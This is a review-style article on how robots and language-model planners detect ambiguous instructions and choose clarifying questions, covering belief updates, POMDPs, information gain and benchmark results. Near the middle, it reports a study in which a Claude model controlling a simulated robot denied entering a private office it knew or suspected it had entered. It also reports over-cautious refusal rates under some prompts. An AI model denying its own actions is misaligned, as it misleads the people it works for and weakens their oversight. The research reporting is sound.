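# Asking clarifying questions to align robots and planning agents with human intent

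## Why an agent would ask instead of guessing

A clarifying question is one that a robot or other planning agent asks a person, before or during a task, to find out what the person wants. People often leave things out of their instructions, and a human listener who cannot fill the gap from context will usually ask. Research on robots that do the same goes back to remotely driven vehicles and the first talking service robots in the late 1990s, and now includes robots that plan with large language models.

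Suppose someone tells a household robot to "bring me the mug", and the kitchen counter holds a red mug, a blue mug and a green mug. The person wants the blue one. The robot can guess, look for more evidence, such as whether one of the mugs has fresh coffee in it, or ask.

### What a capable robot still lacks

A more skilled robot still may not know which of three mugs a person wants. A better camera would help it find all three, and a better gripper would help it lift any of them without slipping, but unless the room contains a clue, only the person can tell it which one they mean.

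Capable models often guess anyway. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and can write plans for robots. They gave the models photographs of indoor scenes, each with an instruction that a robot should not simply carry out. When the instruction fitted several objects in view, such as "the mug" in a scene with several mugs, the models held back or asked in only 2.6% of cases, the lowest rate among eight types of faulty instruction. When the object was missing, they did so in 41.3% of cases. Larger models in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family did about as well as smaller ones, and more reasoning effort made them hold back less often. When GPT 5.4 failed to hold back, it most often picked one plausible target and carried on.

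Prompting made a large difference. For Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model built for robots, an explicit policy of holding back when in doubt and a few worked examples raised the rate of holding back across all types of instruction from 18.2% to 93.6%. But every instruction in the benchmark called for holding back, so a planner that never moved would score 100%. The figures also don't show how often the same prompt would make a robot hold back on a clear request. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a study of agents that answer questions about the scenes around them, however, found only superficial gains from prompting, scale and fine-tuning.

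An instruction can fall short in other ways too. *SG-CoT* (2026) points out that "Pick up the cup" is a problem when there are no cups as well as when there are several. "Get me something to eat" has many valid readings in almost any kitchen. The three mugs are about the simplest case, so they are a good example for defining the terms.

### Intent, belief and the effect of an answer

A person's intent, or goal, is the outcome they want, and their instruction may state it only in part. The robot cannot observe the intent, so it can at best hold a belief, which is a probability for each possible intent. Suppose the robot has seen this person drink from the red mug more often than from the others, so it initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to red, 0.3 to blue and 0.2 to green. Its best guess is the red mug, but based on these probabilities, that guess has a 50% chance of being wrong.

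The robot asks "Which mug would you like?" and its speech recogniser returns "blue". Suppose the recogniser returns the right colour 80% of the time and each of the two wrong colours 10% of the time. The robot then updates its belief using Bayes' rule. For each mug, it multiplies its old belief by the chance of hearing "blue" if the person wanted that mug, then divides by the sum of these products (here 0.31) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

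| Mug wanted | Belief before | Chance of hearing "blue" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The blue mug is now the most likely choice, at 77%. A perfect speech recogniser would have raised it to 100%. Because some doubt remains, a robot with an unreliable recogniser may sensibly check once more before it sets off.

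How the robot should act on a belief depends on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. A reward function scores outcomes or behaviour by how well they serve the person. For example, the right mug scores high, the wrong mug low, and a needless question slightly below zero. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, and a good policy yields high average reward.

The usual model for step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, use the standard definition (S, A, P, R, γ): a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving between states after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor, which makes later reward count for less. In an MDP, the agent knows which state it is in. A robot does not know this if the state includes which mug the person wants.

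A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops the assumption. It adds a set of observations (here, the words that come out of the recogniser), the probability of each observation in each state (the 80% and 10% above) and a starting belief. Its policy maps beliefs to actions, so a question that doesn't move a mug or earn any reward by itself can still be useful if the answer changes the agent's belief and leads it to a better next action. In an MDP whose state already includes the person's intent, the agent would have no reason to ask.

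### Other things a robot might say to a person

*Towards Overcoming Miscommunication in Situated Dialogue by Asking Questions* (Marge and Rudnicky, 2011) sorts the questions that a robot might need when following route directions. "Did you mean the door on your right or my right?" is a clarifying question in the sense used here, because the instruction allows both readings. Repeating the instruction and adding "Did I get that right?" is better described as a confirmation, because it offers a reading that the robot already favours (Marge and Rudnicky count it as a yes/no clarification). In the kitchen, the robot would confirm by holding up the red mug and asking "this one?" A yes settles which mug the person wants, but a no, even one heard perfectly, leaves a 60% chance of blue and a 40% chance of green.

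A robot that cannot reach the shelf may ask someone to lift the mug down. This is a request for physical help, and the reply changes what the robot can do but doesn't clarify which mug the person wants. In a comparison query, the robot instead shows two behaviours, such as carrying the mug fast or carrying it slowly and upright, and the person says which they prefer. The answers usually help train a reward function meant for many later tasks, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to such human judgements.

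A person can also correct the robot after it guesses. If the robot brings the red mug and the person says "no, the blue one", the correction carries as much information as an answer to a question would have. This is the best argument for guessing, because the person is interrupted only when the guess was wrong. The argument is fairly strong for mugs, but it weakens quickly as mistakes become harder to undo. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the bowls on the counter is metal. A wrong guess could ruin the microwave or start a fire, and the correction would come too late.

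### The steps between an instruction and an action

An agent that asks well has to recognise that the instruction is ambiguous, choose a question, weigh the disruption of asking against how much the answer is likely to help, and use the answer to update its belief. It then either acts or repeats the process.

Williams, Yazdani and colleagues (2018), in *Dempster-Shafer theoretic resolution of referential ambiguity*, divide clarification into six stages, from identifying the uncertainty to synthesising the speech. In their design, the robot decides whether to speak before it chooses what to say. The opposite order could also be justified, because whether an interruption is worthwhile depends on the question. "Which mug would you like?" can settle the matter with a one-word answer, while "Do you want a mug?" would waste the person's time. But their decision stage covers points that any design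 has to address: whether the robot is allowed to ask, whether this person is likely to know the answer, and whether it would be better to go and look. The robot may also have to wait if the person is in the middle of a conversation.

The mug scene resembles an experiment in the same paper, in which Williams and colleagues asked 30 people, recruited online, to imagine telling a robot to "pick up the mug" when there were between two and six mugs of different colours on a table. With two mugs, 70% preferred the robot to name both. With three, only 20% wanted the full list, and the rest preferred "Which mug would you like?" 80% also chose "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" over "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?", which fits the idea that people like a sign that the robot has understood what they want done. The sample was small and the scenario was imagined, so these results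 are only hints for designers, but they suggest that people don't always prefer the most informative question. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) address this tension in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, building questions based on both how well an attribute separates the candidate objects and how easily a person can answer.

### From remote driving to language-model planners

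Early robots that asked questions mostly did not ask about intent. In *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe collaborative control, a way of driving vehicles remotely in which the robot can question its operator while it works and treats the operator as one more source of information. In one trial, they put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The sonar detected an obstacle, and the robot stopped, sent a camera picture and asked whether it could drive through. The operator looked at the picture and answered yes, and the robot drove on.

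The system had ten such queries. They concerned the surroundings ("Is this a rock?"), the robot's own settings, or physical help ("My motors are stalled. Can you come over and help?"), and none was about what the operator was trying to achieve. Collaborative control added the robot's right to start the exchange and a rough model of the person answering. A profile for each type of user recorded how accurate their answers were likely to be, how much they knew, and how often the robot could reasonably question them. The robot could question an expert at any time, but it was to ask a novice less often and put less trust in the replies.

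That last precaution turned out to matter. Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, watched eight people drive such a robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour each. After three questions in quick succession, one said he was tired of answering and ignored the robot until it would not move. Another set a temperature limit very high so that the robot would not bother her again. The second reaction is arguably worse, because the robot received an answer and could not detect that its questions had distorted the answer.

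*Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) describes Florence Nightingale, or "Flo", a prototype nursing-home robot that could tell the time, read out medication and television schedules, and drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. Earlier dialogue systems had used MDPs in which the state described the progress of the conversation. Roy and colleagues made the state the user's intention, which the robot could only infer from a noisy microphone, so the problem became a POMDP. It had 13 states and 20 actions, and half the actions were clarifications or confirmations. The robot typically earned 100 points for satisfying a request, lost about 1 for asking a relevant question, and lost 100 for most wrong actions, with a heavier penalty for driving off at the wrong moment.

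One of their transcripts shows the policy at work. The recogniser produces "flo go to the that pretty good what", and the robot asks where it should go. The recogniser garbles the next utterance too, so the robot tries to confirm a place. When the recogniser then picks up the word "bedroom", the robot's belief narrows sharply and it goes to the bedroom. It loses two points for asking questions and gains a hundred for going to the bedroom.

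Even 13 states were too many for an exact solution at the time, so the planner worked from a summary of the belief, consisting of the most likely intention and the entropy, a measure of how spread out the belief is. Over 100 simulated dialogues it earned about 231 points per dialogue, against 50 for a conventional MDP. This test favoured the planner, because the simulated users came from the same hand-built model it had used. A trial with three real people gave similar results, though Roy and colleagues call it preliminary. For one person, errors fell from 0.55 to 0.1 per request. For the person whose speech was recognised best, the two systems earned nearly the same reward, as one would expect, since a robot has less to ask about when it recognises speech well. Roy and colleagues also thought their robot was overly cautious, because it kept verifying until it was certain, and found its behaviour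 extremely sensitive to numbers they had set by hand.

Flo's uncertainty was limited to a short list of errands that its designers had written down. Language-model planners, in which a large language model turns an instruction and a description of the scene into steps for a robot, removed that limit. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes this as a change from a fixed library of labelled commands to instructions in the user's own words. In SayCan, an early example by Ahn and colleagues, the language model scores how likely each of the robot's skills is to be a useful next step, and a second model estimates the chance that the robot can carry out that skill from where it stands. The system multiplies the two numbers, executes the skill with the highest product, and repeats the process until the top choice is "done".

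Ahn and colleagues state that the instruction may be ambiguous, but their procedure has no step for asking. If there were three mugs, it could give "pick up the red mug", "pick up the blue mug" and "pick up the green mug" almost equal scores and would still choose the highest. The near-tie is a sign of doubt that the procedure doesn't use.

In *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a language model plans the robot's actions and can ask a person open questions about the scene, the task or the person's preferences. The question and the reply both go into the model's prompt, and it plans the next step from the longer text. This needs a few examples in the prompt but no extra training. The robot could ask a far wider range of questions than Flo and use answers that nobody had foreseen. But it had no explicit belief like Flo's, and no one-point penalty for each question. The language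 model and its examples determined when to ask, and Ren and colleagues observe that this takes careful prompt engineering to keep the robot from relying on people too much.

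## Recognising that an instruction is ambiguous

A planner built on a language model has to notice that it lacks a fact before it can ask a person for it. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) calls an instruction ambiguous if, in the current surroundings, at least one step of the plan leaves several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. The same instruction can therefore be clear in one kitchen and ambiguous in another. "Pick up the cup" is clear when the counter holds a single cup. With two identical cups, the robot has to choose, but neither is likely to be a bad choice, so it has no reason to ask.

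### Where the missing fact lies

The fact missing from an instruction can lie in the scene, in common knowledge or in the person's mind. If a person asks for the clean mug, the robot may only have to look inside the three mugs on the counter. If they ask for tea, the robot should already know that tea needs hot water. If they ask for "the mug" and mean the blue one, the robot has to ask or guess. Only the last kind of missing fact strictly calls for a question. People can often supply the other kinds too, but then they are doing work that the robot could have done itself.

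*AmbiK* is a set of 2,000 kitchen tasks for testing how well language models handle ambiguous instructions. Its scenes are written lists of objects, so the robot cannot search for hidden ones, and its categories of ambiguity concern only knowledge and preference. The tasks come in 1,000 pairs, each with a clear instruction and an ambiguous one that differs by a few words. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one. The kitchen contains both a ceramic mug and a glass one. Language models wrote the tasks, and Ivanova and colleagues selected and corrected them by hand.

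In 42% of the pairs, the ambiguous version depends on human preferences, as with the two mugs, and a good robot should always ask. Another 42.5% depend on common sense, such as which appliance to use for toasting bread. Here the robot should work out the answer, because people leave out what they expect a listener to know. For example, someone who asks for a salad expects washed vegetables and would have to say if they wanted them unwashed.

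The remaining 15.5% concern safety, for example which plate can go in the microwave. Ivanova and colleagues expect the robot to know this too and count a question as a mistake, even though they write that obvious questions are less annoying when safety is at stake. That scoring seems too strict. Common knowledge covers which plates are microwave-safe but not whether a guest has a nut allergy, and a robot that can't tell which kind of fact it is missing would do better to ask.

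Earlier conversation can also supply the missing fact. If someone says "Bring me the ceramic cup" and then "Put the cup on the kitchen table", the second instruction clearly refers to the ceramic cup. *AmbiK* leaves out such history to keep the comparison fair, so some of its instructions probably seem more ambiguous than they would in a home.

### Reading doubt from a model's outputs

A robot that holds a belief over possible goals can measure its doubt by the entropy of that belief, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each goal. For the three mugs, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. After the robot hears "blue" through its unreliable microphone, the entropy falls to 0.97 bits. A simpler rule uses only the gap between the two most likely options (0.2 before the answer), and the robot asks when this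 is smaller than a threshold the designer has set.

Both measures cover only the goals on the robot's list. If the person wants a mug that is in the dishwasher and not on the list, the robot may assign nearly all the probability to one listed goal and still be wrong. When the robot uses a language model, its designers also have to extract the probabilities from the model. KnowNo, the method of Ren and colleagues, has the model write several options for the next step and reads off the probability the model gives to each. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of plausible options, and the robot asks for clarification when the set contains more than one.

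Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and four other methods on *AmbiK* with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all far behind today's best. The GPT models in particular scored one option much higher than the rest, so the set usually held only that option and the robot rarely asked. Across the methods, the robot typically asked about nearly every task or almost none, whether or not the task was ambiguous. With GPT-4, KnowNo produced a larger set for the ambiguous version in only 16% of pairs. On the shorter, simpler tasks that Ren and colleagues had used, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 still performed about as well as in their own tests. This suggests that the longer kitchen tasks are harder for it, although the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

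Another approach is to give the model the same prompt many times and see whether the answers agree. LofreeCP, one of the methods in the comparison, combines how often each answer turns up, how close the answers are in meaning and the entropy of the whole sample. It doesn't need the model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't release. It told the pairs apart more often than KnowNo with three of the four models, but its rate was still only 20% with GPT-4 and 44% at best, with Llama-3-8B. (The text of the paper puts every other method below 10%, but its own table gives KnowNo 40% with the same Llama model.)

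Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals uncertainty only if its answers vary. A model that always takes "the mug" to mean the red one will give the same answer every time, even if the user meant another. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistent output can still miss what users intended. It describes a chatbot that looks at a photograph of, say, a messy desk, asks the user how they want it tidied, and then draws the result. The experiment compared this system with Google's Gemini 2.0, which drew a tidy desk straight from the vague request. Over ten attempts per scene, Gemini's pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 is the maximum, yet six users gave them only 1.4 out of 5 for matching what they had intended. When Gemini drew from instructions that the chatbot had clarified, the similarity fell to 0.88 and the rating rose to 2.97.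 The sample was very small, and ten pictures of the same desk will always look somewhat alike, but the pictures that varied most also came closest to what users wanted.

An older system, also called CLARA (Park and colleagues, 2023), sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible before deciding whether to involve the user, according to Liu and Yang's *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026). The infeasible class is useful because asking the user "which mug?" doesn't help when the kitchen has no mugs. Ivanova and colleagues object that many of the ambiguous commands in Park and colleagues' dataset are merely open-ended, like a request to cook something delicious, and that the robot could often just pick one of the many good answers.

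### Telling the model to hold back

The most direct approach is to ask the model whether it is sure. In one method that Ivanova and colleagues tested, the model sees a few examples, then names its most likely next step and labels it "certain" or "uncertain". In most cases, its steps matched the user's intent more often than those of more elaborate methods, but with GPT-4 the method distinguished the ambiguous instruction from its unambiguous counterpart in only 3% of pairs.

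A firmer prompt can make a model hold back more often, but a fair test also needs requests that the model should carry out. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* describes a test with 1,636 answerable questions and 1,636 unanswerable ones of five types, the latter written by annotators. In a preliminary survey, 50 people watched first-person indoor videos and wrote 500 questions that they might ask a robot there. Of these, 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer.

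With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, declined to answer 28.6% of the unanswerable questions. A prompt that told it to watch for such questions raised this to 75.9%, but it also declined many questions it could have answered, and its overall accuracy in deciding when to decline stayed at about 60%. For an agent that explored the building before answering, a detailed prompt raised the rate of declining unanswerable questions to 99.5%, but accuracy was then 49.7%, about the score a robot would get on a balanced test by declining every question.

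More reasoning didn't help either. The largest Qwen3-VL model declined to answer 31.3% of unanswerable questions in its ordinary version and 21.7% in its "thinking" version. Fine-tuning raised the small model's rate to 83%, but the model had learned which words tend to appear in unanswerable questions, such as "who". It did just as well when trained with randomised images, and a simple word-based classifier that never saw an image reached 85%. Relying on these words would fail quickly in a real home, because whether a question has an answer depends on what the robot has seen.

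The results by type are more useful than the averages. The table below shows the share of unanswerable questions that people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models in the main comparison, declined to answer.

| Why the question has no answer | Example | Where the missing fact lies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The video doesn't show it | Who put the vase on the table? | Scene | 86% | 99% |
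| It takes a physical action to find out | What is inside a closed box? | Scene | 61% | 99% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is no bear.) | Nowhere | 40% | 94% |
| It depends on taste | Is the painting beautiful? | Person | 15% | 75% |
| Several objects fit | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | Person | 4% | 89% |

Gemini did best when the scene lacked the evidence and worst when only a person could supply the missing fact, which is when a clarifying question is needed. No model scored above 11% when several objects fitted the description. Yeke and colleagues found the same weakness with newer models and different scenes, so it doesn't seem specific to one benchmark. The test may be a little harsh, though, because a model that described what was on each white cabinet would probably fail, even though many people would be happy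 with that answer.

### Looking instead of asking

A robot can often resolve its uncertainty by moving. Liu and Yang mounted a camera on the gripper of a small robot arm and let a vision-language model choose whether to take another view, ask the user, or commit to an object. The model chooses again after each new view or answer. They compared this robot with one that picked an object from the first view and two that could ask questions but couldn't move the camera before choosing. Each of the four robots faced the same nine tabletop scenes once, for a total of 36 trials.

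In five scenes the right object was in view, but the first picture didn't show the detail that mattered, such as a letter on top of a partly covered box or the volume number of a book. The robot with the moving camera found all five objects without asking a question. The two robots that could only ask also found all five, with one question each time, so in these scenes the moving camera saved the user from answering questions but didn't find more objects. It wasn't always quick, as one of the books took 16 extra views.

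In two scenes, the requested box of medicine was outside the first camera view, and only the robot that could move its camera found it. One of the other robots asked the user about the two boxes it could see. Neither was the right one, so the robot took the wrong medicine when the user picked one of them.

In the last two scenes, the right object depended on what the user wanted, so the robot had to ask. Looking first still helped, because the robot could read the packets and offer three medicines by name, while a robot with a fixed camera could only ask about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". One user replied that they wanted something for stomach and intestinal problems, which arguably still fitted two of the three boxes. The robot with the moving camera identified the right object in all nine scenes and asked three questions in total. The fixed-camera robots each succeeded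 in seven scenes and asked eight or nine questions. Each scene was tried only once, so these results illustrate the benefit of looking first but don't measure it reliably.

In larger spaces, a robot may need to explore as well as get a better view. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes CLUE, a system built for a four-legged Spot robot. One of the robot's tasks was to find "the barrel with the hazardous content" in a place it had never seen. The robot builds a map as it moves, storing a numerical description of what the camera saw in each small block of space. A language model keeps a written account of the goal, the objects it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and what is still uncertain. This account replaces a probabilistic belief, because computing an exact probability for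 every possible state of an unknown building would be impossible.

When the language model names something to look for, CLUE computes a similarity score s between that concept and each block of the map. It then compares the score with those of background concepts such as "ground" and "wall", using

κ = eˢ / (eˢ + Σ_b e^(s_b)),

where s_b is the block's similarity to background concept b. Blocks with a high κ are grouped into candidate objects, and the robot goes to inspect them. If a search for a "red backpack" finds nothing, it can try "backpack" and then "bag". In the barrel task, it ruled out one candidate on sight, pulled tarps off two others and read the signs underneath.

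CLUE completed 13 of 15 tasks, and a version with step-by-step instructions completed 14. A planner that trusted its first search of the map completed 3, and it usually failed because it walked to the wrong object and stopped. This is another case of confident error, which CLUE corrected by looking a second time. CLUE took longer, averaging 223 seconds per task against 115 for the planner that trusted its first search. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each task only once, so a single different outcome would shift a success rate by almost seven percentage points.

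CLUE can't ask its user anything during a task, and its design assumes that the robot can see everything it needs once it reaches the right place. That assumption didn't hold in one of its two failures. When told "I need something to carry my robot outside", it suggested a packing box, but the task called for a cart. Inspecting the box further wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but a short question to the user probably would have.

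Past behaviour can narrow the options too. If a person has shown the robot how they carry a full mug, slowly and upright, the robot has a good idea of what "carefully" means. But a demonstration can also be ambiguous. The person may have walked slowly because the mug was full or because the floor was wet, and the robot may need to see several demonstrations or ask a question to find out which.

### When the robot misreads the scene

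All these methods assume that the robot understands the instruction and its surroundings well enough to be uncertain about the right things. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 1,303 pairs of household instructions. The shorter version in each pair leaves out details that the robot doesn't need, so "heat up the bread with the microwave" might become "heat the bread". Three annotators had to agree independently that each shorter version still had one clear meaning, so a robot had no reason to ask about any of them.

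Across four vision-language models and two ways of organising an agent, the short instructions lowered the success rate by an average of about eight percentage points, or a fifth of its original level. Empty plans, in which the agent proposed no action, became about 50% more common. On a real robot arm, success fell from 50% to 10% when "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" became "put the earphones on the table". The real-arm test covered only one task with ten trials, and the models, including GPT-4o, are old. Still, the results suggest that a robot's difficulty with an instruction doesn't reliably indicate that the instruction is ambiguous, so an agent that asks whenever it struggles will also question people who have already been clear.

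A robot can also misread a situation without registering any doubt. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models, made by Anthropic, in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the situations as text, but when they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figures don't estimate how often this would happen in a home. They do show why a model's good judgement in text is weak evidence that it will stop and ask when it controls a robot. If it fails to identify the knife it is holding, or the toddler in front of it, nothing prompts it to ask.

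A model can also notice a problem without disclosing it. In another of the six situations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. Methods that look for doubt inside a model might have found some in those cases, but the person talking to the robot would not have known about it.

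## Choosing which question to ask

A robot that can't tell which mug a person wants could ask about the colour or the size, hold one up and ask "this one?", or just ask "which one?" A common method is to estimate how much each question would reduce the robot's uncertainty and ask the one with the largest expected reduction. The method comes from statistics. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley on how much information an experiment provides. In the robot's case, asking the question is the experiment and the person's answer is the result.

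### Entropy and expected information gain

The starting point is H(G), the entropy of the robot's belief over the possible goals. With n equally likely goals, the formula given earlier comes to log₂ n bits. After the robot asks question q and hears answer a, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule and is left with a new entropy, H(G | q, a). The robot doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the answers it might hear. The expected information gain is the average fall in entropy:

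EIG(q) = H(G) − Σ_a p(a | q) H(G | q, a).

Suppose there are four mugs, and the robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting each one. Three are blue and one is red; two are large and two are small. The entropy of this distribution is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| Question | Answer | Chance of this answer | Mugs left | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour? | Blue | 3/4 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
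| What colour? | Red | 1/4 | 1 | 0 bits |
| What size? | Large | 1/2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| What size? | Small | 1/2 | 2 | 1 bit |

Asking about colour leaves 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits of uncertainty on average, a gain of 0.81. Asking about size always leaves 1 bit, a gain of 1, so the robot should ask about size. When each goal allows only one answer, as here, the gain equals the entropy of the answer. The best question is then the one whose answer the robot finds hardest to predict, and no yes/no question can gain more than 1 bit.

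The average matters because a single answer can mislead. If the person says "red", the colour question removes all 2 bits, but if they say "blue", it removes only 0.42. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) takes the average for this reason. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for language models that answer open-ended queries, instead simulates a user's answer to each candidate question and picks the question whose answer reduces entropy most. With the mugs, a simulated "red" would make colour look twice as useful as size.

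The calculation covers only the next question, so the robot repeats it after each answer. If the red mug is small, for example, the answer "large" leaves two blue mugs, and the robot has to ask about something other than colour. The gain measures only how far the belief narrows, so a question can score well even if every answer would lead the robot to the same action.

### From a spoken command to a scored question

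Deits, Tellex and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, applied this idea to whole commands in ordinary language. Imagine a robotic forklift that hears "put the pallet on the truck" in a yard with several pallets and trucks. The system uses a model called Generalized Grounding Graphs, which first splits the sentence into phrases. For each phrase λᵢ, the model has to find a referent, which may be an object ("the pallet"), a place ("on the truck") or an action ("put"). A true-or-false variable φᵢ records whether the phrase and the proposed referent match. The model learns to estimate the probability of a match from commands that people have labelled, and it multiplies these probabilities to score a reading of the whole command:

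p(Φ | Λ, Γ) = Πᵢ p(φᵢ | λᵢ, Γᵢ).

Γᵢ contains the referents that matter for phrase i. For "on the truck", it includes the truck as well as the place.

The robot can now work out a separate belief, with its own entropy, for each phrase. If it is nearly certain about the truck but completely uncertain about which pallet the person means, it should ask about the pallet. It can ask a yes/no question about one candidate, ask an open question about the phrase ("What do the words 'the pallet' refer to?"), or ask the person to rephrase the command. Deits and colleagues choose both the type of question and its subject by the expected reduction in entropy.

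A yes-or-no answer tells the model whether one phrase matches one object. An open reply, such as "the one next to the fence", goes through the same parser as the command, and the model attaches the reply's phrases to the pallet it was already trying to identify. The command and the reply then narrow the choice together, so even a somewhat ambiguous reply can help.

In experiments, the robot interpreted commands more accurately when it asked questions, and it needed fewer questions than with simpler ways of choosing them. Like other methods that rely on uncertainty, this one doesn't help when the model is confident about the wrong pallet.

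The wording of the open question is also a problem. Williams and Scheutz, in *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, argue that someone who asks for ice cream and hears "What do the words 'ice cream' refer to?" can't tell whether the robot has understood that it should bring some. "Which flavour would you like?" asks for the same information and shows that the robot has understood the request.

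### Asking about attributes

A robot can also ask about an object it cannot see. *Semantically-Driven Disambiguation for Human-Robot Interaction* (Dogan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to work out where in a home to find an object such as a wine glass. People often don't know the answer to the obvious question, "Where is it?" In a preliminary study, 10 people watched a video tour of a house, and then each told an imagined robot to fetch eight objects. Only 29 of the 80 instructions gave the correct room and location, and 16 gave a wrong place.

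Their robot therefore asks about the object itself. A model trained on labelled images predicts the room from what the person has said, and if its top choice has a probability of 0.65 or less, the robot asks a follow-up question. For each attribute the person hasn't mentioned, such as material, fullness or cleanliness, the robot tries the possible values, checks how each would change the prediction, and computes the information gain. A dirty glass is more likely to be in the kitchen than in a bedroom, so cleanliness may be worth asking about. Once the robot has chosen a room, it adds the room to the description and predicts the location within it, asking more questions if necessary.

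Dogan and colleagues tested this on 713 descriptions of 20 objects that could plausibly be in several places, with at most two questions per object. Without questions, the model's first choice of room was right 22% of the time. This rose to 58% with randomly chosen questions and 72% with the most informative ones. For the location within the room, the figures were 30%, 50% and 61%. Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all, but choosing informative ones added a useful amount with about the same number of questions (1.80 on average, against 1.88 for random ones). The answers came from labels that annotators had agreed on, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when people misremember details about an object.

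The system also takes the shortcut of treating all possible values of an attribute as equally likely, which can change the question it asks. With the four mugs, "red" would get the same weight as "blue", although only one mug is red. The apparent gain from asking the colour would rise from 0.81 to 1.21 bits, and the robot would ask about colour instead of size. Counting how many candidates have each value, as Terashima and colleagues do, avoids this error and adds almost no computation.

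Attributes are also useful when the robot has found several candidates. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated robot a request such as "find the cabinet" in a home it has never seen. The robot explores until it has found five cabinets, if it can, and picks out the two that are most alike. A language model lists properties that the two share, and a second model checks which of these best separates them from the others. The robot then asks, for example, "Is there a red box nearby?", discards the cabinets that don't fit the answer, and repeats. The property doesn't have to be unique to the right cabinet. If all five are equally likely and the property separates two from the other three, the answer provides 0.97 bits of information, close to the one-bit maximum for a yes/no question.

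In one set of simulated homes, this robot, which asked yes/no questions, reached the right object in 23.7% of trials and asked 2.2 questions on average. Another version collected candidates in the same way but asked open questions about each one. It succeeded in 17.5% of trials and averaged 4.1 questions. Both rates are low mainly because the robot often failed to find the right object, which no choice of question could have prevented. This caused 436 of the yes/no version's 634 failures.

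### Language models as question writers

The systems described so far choose from a fixed set of attributes or fill in a template. Language models can write questions about almost anything, but they aren't necessarily good at picking the best one. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to write candidate questions and information gain to choose among them.

In *APRICOT*, a robot has to put groceries in a fridge the way its user likes. The robot sees two demonstrations, and a language model writes five possible user preferences that fit both. For each pair of preferences, the model writes two yes/no questions that might tell them apart, for 20 in all. A language model then plays a user with each preference in turn, and the robot uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to calculate each question's expected information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest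 gain, updates the probabilities of the five preferences, and stops asking once it has a plan that should do well under the preferences that remain likely.

Over 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT found a preference equivalent to the right one 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that ran the whole conversation itself succeeded 39% of the time, and APRICOT asked 72% fewer questions than it did. With no questions at all, the success rate was 35%, so asking many questions barely helped when the language model had to choose them and interpret the answers. A third system, which also wrote out candidate preferences first but left the other decisions to a language model, reached 43%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of choosing questions, because APRICOT also has its own rules for updating its belief and for stopping. It also assumes that one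 of its five candidate preferences is right. If all five are wrong, it can at best find the closest one, whatever questions it asks.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage outside robotics. A language model that chose its questions by expected information gain did substantially better than one that relied on prompting alone, both at 20 Questions and at working out what users like.

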